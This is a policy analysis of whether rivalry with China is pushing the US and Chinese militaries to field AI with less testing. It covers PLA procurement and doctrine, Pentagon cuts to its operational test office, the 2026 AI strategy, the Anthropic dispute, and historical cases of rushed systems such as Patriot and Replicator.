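Chinese official texts divide military modernization into three overlapping stages. Stokes (2024) explained in testimony to a congressional commission that mechanization means fielding modern equipment, informatization means linking it through networks, and "intelligentization" means adding AI and other new technologies. The PLA expects to fight "intelligentized warfare" after the last stage, with AI helping to find targets, direct forces and steer weapons.

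Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in his report to the 2017 Communist Party congress, and the 2021 five-year plan called for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to be pursued together. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are vague on purpose. Foreign analysts therefore rely on less official texts. The Washington Times (2026) described one by Chai Shan, a military author, who expects uncrewed aircraft under AI control to lead future air battles. A US Air Force think tank said the text had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", but that is an American judgement, and the text is a forecast that doesn't order the PLA to field anything.

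American officials often cite three Chinese target dates, and their reading of the first two goes further than the Chinese wording.

| Date | Chinese goal | American reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, the PLA's centenary | Speed up all three stages of modernization together | Be able to win a war over Taiwan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Displace the United States as the leader in AI |
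| 2035 | "Basically complete" military modernization | Much the same |

China added the 2027 milestone in late 2020, according to Beyond the Horizon, a think tank that compared successive Pentagon reports. The Pentagon's December 2025 report takes the milestone to mean that the PLA should be ready to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 (reported in Breaking Defense, 2025), which does not imply that China plans to start one.

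The 2030 goal comes from a civilian plan that China's cabinet issued in 2017. The plan also calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment, according to a translation quoted in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

The 2027 goal gives officers who must show progress by then a reason to declare AI systems ready, even though none of these dates is a deadline for fielding a particular system. The V-22 Osprey's managers skipped tests to meet a funding deadline, and Chinese officers could do the same to meet a political one, regardless of what the Pentagon does.

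### What the PLA orders, and how soon it wants delivery

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on requests for command, intelligence, cyber and targeting systems, and found none for a major weapon. Most of the projects were small, and many had to be finished within three to six months of signing.

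One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for software that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to make deepfakes, including by replacing people's faces. A more recent request, from August 2025, was for a DeepSeek-based tool to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick.

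Some of these contracts include testing. The PLA asked suppliers to test deepfake systems as well as build and install them, and one request for a deepfake detector included three benchmark datasets that could be used to measure its performance. Other requests set performance targets. For example, some units wanted cameras that could identify a person from the side with up to 97 per cent accuracy, or with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. Probasco and colleagues don't say how many requests require tests or who carries them out.

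An error-rate target means little unless somebody checks it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a camera errs less than once in 10 million attempts, testers would need about 30 million independent trials without an error. A computer could compare that many stored photographs, but testers couldn't take 30 million new ones at a base gate in fog.

Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were for prototypes, and that the PLA expected some to fail. If they are right, a three-month deadline is not evidence of rushed fielding, because a unit that buys a cheap prototype, tries it and rejects it has tested it. Fielding is rushed only if the unit starts relying on the prototype without the evaluation that PLA rules or testers called for. The requests don't show whether that happened, or whether the projects produced anything usable.

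Contract awards are a step closer to use than requests are. CSET found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, fewer than a third as many as the requests. The gap is a reason not to count each request as a new capability. It doesn't show that most requests failed, because the PLA may not publish every award and one contract may follow several notices.

### Parades, exercises and use

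At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, The Decoder reported. The parade doesn't prove that the aircraft can fly a mission with the jets, or that any unit has received one.

Exercises are better evidence, because troops have to operate the equipment. According to the Syrian news agency SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2026 report describes PLA exercises this year in which crewed and uncrewed systems worked together and AI recognized targets and assigned weapons to them. The commission also describes systems China has shown this year, including the Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones, and a swarm called Atlas. The exercises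 suggest that some units have AI systems to train with, but they don't show how many units have them or how often the AI chose the wrong target.

Claims that the PLA uses AI day to day often rest on purchase notices. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a secondhand account of a report by two House committees, states that the PLA is "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training. The evidence it describes is that the PLA sought servers to run the models for a command system and explored running them on networks cut off from the internet. One of the better-supported uses is outside combat. DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's effort to modernize its medical services, according to an FDD analysis cited by The Cipher Brief.

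### What Chinese researchers say about testing

Bresnick told Lawfare that many Americans worry China will cut corners on testing because it feels it has to catch up. To find out what Chinese experts thought, he read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

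Many of the writers don't trust the technology. They complain that nobody can explain why a neural network reaches a decision, and that one trained on too little data fails in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy tries to deceive it. Some fear that such systems could attack civilians or Chinese troops, or start a war nobody wanted.

They also doubt that the PLA has the data to do better. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data was on paper and seldom digitized. China hasn't fought a war in more than 40 years, so much of its data comes from exercises, which are smaller and less intense than combat. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy would have been trying to mislead the sensors. According to SANA, the November 2026 commission report found that Chinese researchers still regard a lack of varied real-world data as an obstacle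 for uncrewed systems, and suggested that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could help.

Communications are another worry, because drones send back more video than military networks can carry and an enemy can jam the links. Some writers conclude that drones should operate with less human control. These problems give the PLA a practical reason to field weapons with more autonomy, which need more testing. It would have this reason even if the United States had no such weapons.

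On testing itself, the writers agree that it is essential and complain about how China does it:

- Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.
- The tests are expensive and can be dangerous.
- China lacks common standards for testing AI-enabled weapons.
- Testers struggle to measure how "intelligent" a system is.

Several papers propose remedies, such as standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and dedicated sites for testing uncrewed equipment. Some recommend that suppliers test every part separately before anyone tests the whole, so a drone would have to pass alone and then in a swarm.

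These articles suggest that Chinese experts care about testing but that Chinese testing is weak. The writers attribute the weakness to missing standards, high costs and the difficulty of the task, not to pressure from a rival. If they are right, the PLA could field poorly tested AI even if it is not in a hurry.

Bresnick warns that many of the writers had no access to secret work and that censorship may have removed some criticism. His search terms may also have favoured writers who were already worried. He looked for articles that mentioned AI or machine learning together with weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and people who write about strategic stability tend to fear losing it. The articles also predate the spread of large language models, so they show little about how the PLA tests DeepSeek tools today.

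### Rules, purges and false reports

The PLA does have general rules for testing weapons. Regulations in force since February 2022 require performance tests, operational tests and then assessments in service, a sequence much like the American one. But a general requirement to test equipment doesn't provide a standard for judging neural networks, which is the kind of standard the researchers wanted.

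Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden on human control covers only nuclear weapons. In a broader position paper published in December 2021, China's foreign ministry said that weapon systems must stay under human control and that people should be able to halt them. Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the paper does not name officials who must approve an autonomous weapon or list tests the weapon must pass. It is a diplomatic document, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders must do.

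The way the PLA is commanded could make officers more cautious. Political commissars share authority with military commanders, which may limit initiative and slow decisions in a war, according to *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report on the PLA's weaknesses (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026). Xi has also removed many senior commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Officers who have seen their superiors removed may not want to approve a new system that could fail.

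The same fear could make him hide a failure instead. Jones and colleagues say corruption in the PLA and its suppliers has led to defective weapons, false training certificates and falsified evaluation reports. Some of those reports probably concern troops, but a military that tolerates false reports about troops is likely to get them about equipment too. A system can then pass every test on paper without having been tested, and nobody outside could tell it from a properly tested one.

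Suppliers also falsify documents. In February 2026 the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust, the winner of one of its biggest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, calls the offence common. The ban shows that PLA buyers enforce at least some rules on paperwork.

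Purges don't seem to have stopped the build-up. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's findings as short-term turbulence from purges and procurement investigations, alongside steady progress towards the 2027 goal. It is unclear whether the turbulence has made testing stricter. Bribery investigations may improve equipment by removing dishonest suppliers, or they may only lead people to produce neater paperwork.

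Distrust of its officers also gives the PLA its own reason to want AI. Probasco and colleagues write that it sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. That is worrying, because an officer with poor judgement is also less likely to notice when the AI is wrong. Bresnick writes in an article for CEPA that the PLA's centralized decision-making may also prevent it from using such aids well.

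### Does China field faster, and with fewer constraints?

The case that China fields military AI faster rests mainly on how it buys technology. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* argues that military-civil fusion lets Beijing take a commercial technology, bring it into the PLA through contracts, and spread it through further orders and experiments. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. But that total covers ships and missiles as well as software, and neither spending nor contracts measure how soon a unit can use an AI system.

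American software can arrive just as quickly. The US Army developed its recruiting chatbot in less than three months, at the fast end of the PLA's deadlines. The Pentagon has been developing Maven since 2017, and its AI portal has had 2 million users in a week. The PLA's purchase notices can't show how many Chinese soldiers use DeepSeek. Most of the writers Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, though they were writing before 2023. The evidence supports the claim that China orders many prototypes on short deadlines, but not that those prototypes reach ordinary units sooner than American ones do.

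Many of the Chinese military's procurement requests require a supplier to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest companies, and many require Chinese technology. These rules can slow a purchase without making the product any safer.

China's military lacks outside scrutiny. In the United States, GAO publishes faults in weapons programmes and members of Congress can question the officials responsible, but no Chinese auditor or legislator does either in public. American companies can also refuse some military work. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down after the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, The Cipher Brief reported, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Alibaba or Tencent would find it much harder to refuse the PLA openly.

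So the American claim is partly right, because Chinese commanders face fewer outsiders who can stop them. This may get a system into service sooner, but it also removes people who might have found its faults. It is unclear whether the PLA benefits overall, especially if its own reports are unreliable.

### Whether China is reacting to the United States

Some Americans already treat China's speed as a reason to move faster. Probasco and colleagues, for example, conclude that the PLA's short deadlines should encourage Washington to reform military purchasing and experiment more quickly. They also want Washington to adopt AI responsibly.

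China measures itself against the United States. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a rare chance to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". Several of the articles Bresnick read describe American tests of AI systems and argue that China is behind. The PLA's requests focus on finding American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. According to the text in Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon lists a "strategic counterbalance" against the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons among the 2027 goals.

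All this is good evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence of a race to field AI. American submarines worried the PLA long before the Pentagon had any AI to field, and a Chinese programme to find them would make sense even if the Pentagon tested everything slowly. A Chinese order that cited an American programme as the reason to deliver a system early or drop a test would be stronger evidence, but neither Liu's remark nor the requests do that. Bresnick's articles end in 2022 and the main set of requests ends in 2024, so neither can show how China responded to Hegseth's "speed wins" strategy of January 2026.

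Researchers could compare deadlines to see whether the PLA is responding to American haste. If its typical delivery time has fallen since January 2026 for systems the Pentagon is hurrying, such as drone swarms and AI agents, but not for base-security cameras, American haste would be a likely cause. Researchers would need copies of the notices saved when they appeared, because the 2023 and 2024 requests are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual documents, which makes their work harder for others to check.

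Bresnick did find a Chinese reaction that points towards caution. Some writers believed the US military had put off expanding its uncrewed forces until its systems could work together. Taking this as a lesson, they argued for common standards before the PLA built large numbers of uncrewed systems.

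## What has happened to testing at the Pentagon, and why

The public can learn much more about the Pentagon's testers than about the PLA's because GAO can examine the Pentagon's records and publish its findings. In 2026 GAO reported that DOT&E, which independently oversees operational testing, had lost most of its civilian staff. It also reported that the small division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and that nearly half of the plan the division supports was unfinished.

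### The cut to DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end the office's contracts for outside staff. It also put the office's senior executives on leave.

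Sources disagree about how big the office was before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff. GAO later counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them occupied, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). On these figures, the order cut civilian staff or posts by 63 to 76 per cent.

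The office has since recovered a little. GAO's breakdown of posts by type of warfare shows where the cuts lasted, though it must leave some posts out, because its starting figures add up to only 89.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Change, May 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 | −74% |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 | −59% |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 | −57% |
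| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 | −47% |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 | −36% |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 | −10% |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 | −49% |

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. But programmes also finish or merge in ordinary years, and the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

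Each person has more to do, even though the list of programmes is shorter. Before the order, the four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes each. In January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six each. These figures exclude military staff and contractors. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise.

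Oversight is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, the faster pathway that skips many reviews. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this concern but did not present a case of a service doing so.

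The office's access and standing also suffered. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. When its contract stopped, DOT&E staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified programmes. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals when dealing with the services. Hegseth's order eliminated those posts, and more junior staff took on the deputies' roles alongside their own work.

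The action officers warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". DOT&E can't veto fielding, so its influence comes mostly from documenting faults. A commander who knows that a sensor fails in heavy rain can plan around it, but if nobody has recorded the fault, his unit may discover it in combat.

GAO's evidence that oversight shrank is strong because it rests on staffing records and programme lists. Its evidence about the danger to troops is weaker. That evidence comes largely from testers, who are best placed to know but had watched their own office being dismantled, and Military Times points out that GAO confirmed no case of a system reaching troops with an undetected problem. The report is also not mainly about AI. Most of the programmes DOT&E oversees are weapons, and an office chatbot would not normally be among them. However, one of the two directorates that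 the reorganization abolished handled emerging technologies, which presumably include AI.

Outsiders also now find it harder to look for such a case. DOT&E used to publish an annual report on the faults it had found. By 31 July 2026, all its unclassified annual reports were gone from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The legislators called the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure and asked for an explanation.

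### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidance covers both weapons and tools that DOT&E doesn't oversee. In 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets, which include checking that systems work and monitoring them in use. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks. According to Military Times, GAO found that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

The Responsible AI Division, part of CDAO, is supposed to help the services carry out the plan. It was authorized to fill ten posts in 2023, but only three were occupied by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to hire while the office was being restructured. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. GAO notes that CDAO had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

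The division also runs a council where the services and agencies discuss problems with responsible AI, but it didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four organizations told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they had during that time. One such difficulty is that offices interpret the guidance differently, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains.

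GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for recognizing targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives some of their answers:

- Six had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets.
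- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

A good evaluation should identify risks, so the first answer is not obviously bad news. The second is more worrying. Contractors build to the requirements and testers check the system against them, so a safeguard missing from the requirements may never be built or tested. The third is worrying only if the system is close to use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at early stages. A team with a half-built model may reasonably not know who will monitor it later.

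Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Czyz stressed that the tenets come from a memorandum and aren't binding rules. Ten projects are less than 3 per cent of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon reported in February. The survey is therefore evidence that officials apply the guidance unevenly, but not that any of the ten systems went to troops without tests.

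The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR.

### The orders in the January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 included several orders that could directly shorten evaluation. The Department of War told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

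The 30 days have to cover the security check, connecting the model to military systems and any test of how well it does military tasks. A network authorization alone can take far longer, so officials can meet the deadline only by changing the review. They might do this safely, for example by getting a model from its developer before its public release or by automating tests, or they might test less.

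Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. Michael was to establish a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

That power could be broad. The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires of major programmes, but the responsible AI tenets, the test strategies for the middle tier and Directive 3000.09 are all policy. Hegseth's unclassified text exempts none of these from the board's authority and doesn't require the board to publish its waivers. The board may therefore have waived important tests, or it may equally have spent its time on duplicate paperwork.

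Other parts of the strategy reward speed. CDAO must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report monthly on how quickly the priority projects deploy. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those results. Hegseth didn't ask for an error rate, though "impact" could include a system's mistakes. Michael receives the monthly reports and also oversees developmental testing, the Responsible AI Division and the board that can waive requirements. He must therefore show that AI is moving fast while having authority over several of the checks that could slow it down. DOT&E reports to the Secretary and Congress instead, which makes its loss of staff more serious.

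Not all of the strategy works against testing. One of its seven priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve AI-enabled simulation, which testers could also use. Another, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI.

Orders to hurry don't always speed up the work. The Pentagon missed the July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects, although one of them, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use. The autonomous warfare command that Hegseth announced in September is too new to have a track record.

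### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also limit how a military uses their AI, and the strategy aimed to end such limits. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026).

The same demand led to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's contract limited the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then turned to other vendors, and a legal battle followed.

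This argument was partly about testing. Dario Amodei said in February that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If he was right, the contract limit was a crude safety check, because it kept an unready model out of a weapon even if the Pentagon's testers missed the problem. The Pentagon can answer that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight, and that its rules already require tests of autonomous weapons. That answer is reasonable as long as those rules stay in force and there are enough staff to apply them.

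The dispute was at least as much about who controls the technology as about beating China to it. Hegseth's order came in a passage about removing "ideological tuning" and "usage policy constraints", and a department that cared only about getting the best models quickly would hesitate to drive away one of the few companies that make them. The dispute also doesn't show that the Pentagon was about to field an untested weapon.

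### Memorandum 11

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, made the government's position in that quarrel policy for all the security agencies. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI. The memorandum also presses agencies to work more closely with AI developers. The FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, for example, must build "deep, proactive" relationships with them, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

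The memorandum aims to speed up the deployment of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and agencies to test them for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the plan includes independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. He thinks it requires both speed and safeguards.

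But the new memorandum drops the several layers of review before deployment that its predecessor required, according to Small Wars Journal. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. EPIC's complaint is about civil liberties more than weapons testing, so the journal's point matters more here. An agency still has to test its AI, but fewer people have to agree that the tests were good enough. How much this weakens evaluation depends on whether the agencies build and staff the test facilities that Nguyen describes, and the seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division are a bad sign.

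### What Congress did

Congress responded to the DOT&E cuts with section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The section requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for contracts with research centres that support it. The section doesn't set a minimum number of staff, so the Pentagon can argue that 45 civilians are enough.

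Legislators also asked the Pentagon to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act passing, on how the reorganization had affected testing. The Pentagon still hadn't sent the report in May. The letter Warren's office published argues that the department is failing to meet section 904, and asks for the study behind the cuts and the names of any companies that helped choose which programmes DOT&E would stop overseeing.

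GAO made no formal recommendations in its June report, but it identified choices for Congress. The most important for military AI is whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes. Without that requirement, the Secretary or the director can leave them off DOT&E's oversight list.

### Checking the causes against dates and documents

Rivalry with China could explain all, some or none of these changes. The reasons officials gave at the time are a good place to start.

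| Date | Event | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces the Replicator drone programme | China's advantage in numbers |
| Late 2024 | The responsible AI council stops meeting | Other work, including guidance on generative AI |
| May 2025 | Hegseth cuts DOT&E | Redundancy, efficiency and faster deployment |
| November 2025 | Hegseth overhauls how the Pentagon buys weapons | More risk in buying means less risk in war |
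| January 2026 | Hegseth issues the AI strategy | A race with unnamed adversaries, fuelled by commercial innovation |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Memorandum 11 | Demand for AI, and competitors who neglect human oversight |

The Pentagon's problems with responsible AI began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The council stopped meeting under President Biden, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that two basic documents on the Pentagon's AI policy were still drafts in June 2024. Officials told GAO that they had been busy writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide work on AI risks, as one would expect of a small office struggling to keep up with new commercial technology. Some of that guidance may have improved evaluation. Hostility to regulation can't explain these early problems. The current administration's restructuring then prolonged them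 by discouraging hiring.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for the DOT&E order. Hegseth mentioned neither China nor AI. The order refers to deploying the best systems "rapidly", but most of it is about cutting "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and saving more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its internal review of inefficiencies involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was then cutting staff across the civilian government. This is what one would expect from an administration that wanted a smaller bureaucracy.

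Hegseth may have thought China too obvious to mention, so it also helps to look at where the cuts fell. If the aim was to get weapons for a war over Taiwan past the testers, oversight of ships, aircraft, satellites and cyber tools should have been cut most. By January 2026, land and expeditionary warfare had lost the largest share of its posts, 74 per cent. Naval warfare had lost 47 per cent, while space and cyber had recovered most of their posts. The numbers are small, and some expeditionary equipment would be used in the Pacific, but the pattern fits better with a Pentagon that rebuilt oversight where it expected to need it for a war with China.

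The timing also gives little support to the rivalry explanation. DOT&E's list had 266 programmes in fiscal year 2023 and 265 in 2024, when American officials were already worried about China. It shrank only after the administration changed.

Replicator is the clearest example from that earlier period. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's main advantage, its greater number of ships, missiles and people. This is good evidence that fear of China can give a military AI programme a fixed deadline. Press reports put deliveries by the end of that period, August 2025, in the hundreds.

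But Hicks kept the checks when she set the deadline. She said the Pentagon would stick to its responsible approach to AI, and it had reissued Directive 3000.09 that January. In his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden also warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors, yet he required the layers of review that Trump later dropped. The Biden and Trump administrations both feared China, and rivalry may have made both of them hurry, but it doesn't explain why only Trump's removed so much of the oversight.

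The case for rivalry as a cause is strongest for the January 2026 strategy. In it, Hegseth writes of an "arms race" and names testing as an obstacle, which comes closest of all these texts to linking urgency to shorter evaluation. The unclassified text doesn't name China, but no other country is a plausible rival for AI dominance, and Michael and Stanley, the officials responsible for carrying out the strategy, have both talked about China in public. A classified annex may be more specific.

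Hegseth gives another cause in the same document. He says the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector, and his 30-day deadline starts when an American company releases a model, regardless of what China has done. This is what the commercial explanation predicted. But Hegseth also wants updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt", so fear of an enemy is a reason for the Pentagon to keep up with the pace that companies set.

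The remaining explanations account for less:

- *Lessons from Ukraine* probably influenced the drone programmes. They help explain why Replicator favoured large numbers of cheap drones, and perhaps the new autonomous warfare command, but they don't explain why the Pentagon would cut oversight of every kind of weapon.
- *The war with Iran* began too late to explain the January strategy, as well as the DOT&E cuts, though it could have added to the urgency behind Memorandum 11.
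- *Suppliers' interests* match some of the orders, since faster buying and fewer approvals help companies sell. But Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" rule against one leading supplier's wishes. Whether companies helped to shorten DOT&E's list is still a question from legislators, with no public answer.

If rivalry were the main cause, the pressure should have eased when relations with Beijing improved. Trump and Xi agreed a truce on export controls at the end of October 2025. About a week later, Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and his AI strategy followed in January. Military planners don't change course after every summit, so this is only modest evidence against rivalry as the main cause. But it suggests that a single improvement in relations won't bring the testers back.

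The causes also reinforce each other. An administration that already disliked oversight could use fear of China to justify removing it, and Hegseth's demand for speed does more harm because his earlier order left fewer people to object. Still, the best-documented loss of testing capacity, at DOT&E, has the weakest connection to China. The January strategy has a stronger connection, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many tests it has shortened. The Barrier Removal Board's records could help show how much the rivalry with China has reduced testing, if they list the tests the board waived and the reasons officials gave for requesting the waivers.

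## How hurried military systems have performed in use

Losing testers and shortening reviews does harm only if fuller evaluation would have caught faults that mattered and waiting would not have done more harm. A failure alone doesn't prove this, because thoroughly tested weapons fail too. For each system, it helps to know why people rushed, which checks they skipped, and whether those checks would have found the fault. The older cases involve little or no modern AI, but investigators and auditors have published much more about them.

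### Patriot and the homeland interceptors

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries had about a minute to react to an incoming missile, so they ran the system mostly in automatic mode. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

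A British inquiry found that Patriot's software defined anti-radar missiles too broadly for the threats in Iraq, that the crew had not trained to spot false alarms, and that the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Training had therefore already revealed this weakness, and the Army needed to correct it or stop crews relying so heavily on the automatic mode. Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, so the crews' decisions were more hurried than its fielding. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave even a very rare error many chances to happen.

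The interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles are a clearer case of fielding before testing. In December 2002 President George W. Bush, worried about countries such as North Korea, ordered the Pentagon to start fielding them in 2004. The first went into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, before the system had passed a realistic operational test. That version first hit a target in September 2006, and the Pentagon didn't test the system against a target with intercontinental range until 2017.

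The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system hit its target in five of eight intercept tests before the first interceptor went into its silo, and in seven of twelve from then to the end of 2023. These counts exclude one test in which the target failed. GAO reported in 2013 that the Missile Defense Agency had begun fielding a newer version of the interceptor before proving that it worked. That version missed in both of its 2010 tests, and the expected cost of proving and repairing it rose from $236 million to about $1.2 billion.

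Interceptors that hit about half the time may still be better than none, because the military can fire several at one missile. If each had a 7 in 12 chance of hitting, four would stop the missile about 97 per cent of the time, provided their failures were independent. But interceptors with the same design flaw can all fail together. A flaw of this kind, vibration inside the interceptor, spoiled one of the 2010 tests. Nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the known harm from haste is wasted money and perhaps too much confidence.

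### Drone boats and Replicator

The Pentagon's Replicator program, which was rushed out of fear of China, had delivered only hundreds of the thousands of drones it promised by its August 2025 deadline. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that some of the systems officials had chosen were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Longer testing might have exposed the unreliable models before officials chose them, but it would not have sped up production.

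The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril software had stopped responding to commands and sat idle during a Navy exercise off California in May. Sailors warned afterwards of a risk to life. Anduril replied that tests are meant to find faults and that such failures are a normal part of development.

That is a fair reply about an exercise, though it would be a poor one if units already depended on the boats. The Navy learned near its own coast that the boats could stall, when it might have learned this in a war, so the episode supports testing in realistic conditions.

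### Iron Dome, mine-resistant vehicles and Ukraine's drones

Advocates of speed can point to successes such as Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. Israel began developing it after Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets at the country in 2006. Brigadier General Daniel Gold, who ran military research at the defence ministry, ordered full development before the responsible authorities had approved it, and Israel's state comptroller later criticized him for this. But the developers still tested the interceptors against rockets on a range before Israel deployed the first battery in March 2011. It shot down a rocket from Gaza less than two weeks later. Israel has claimed a success rate of around 90 per cent, although Theodore Postol, a missile expert at MIT, has argued that the true rate was far lower.
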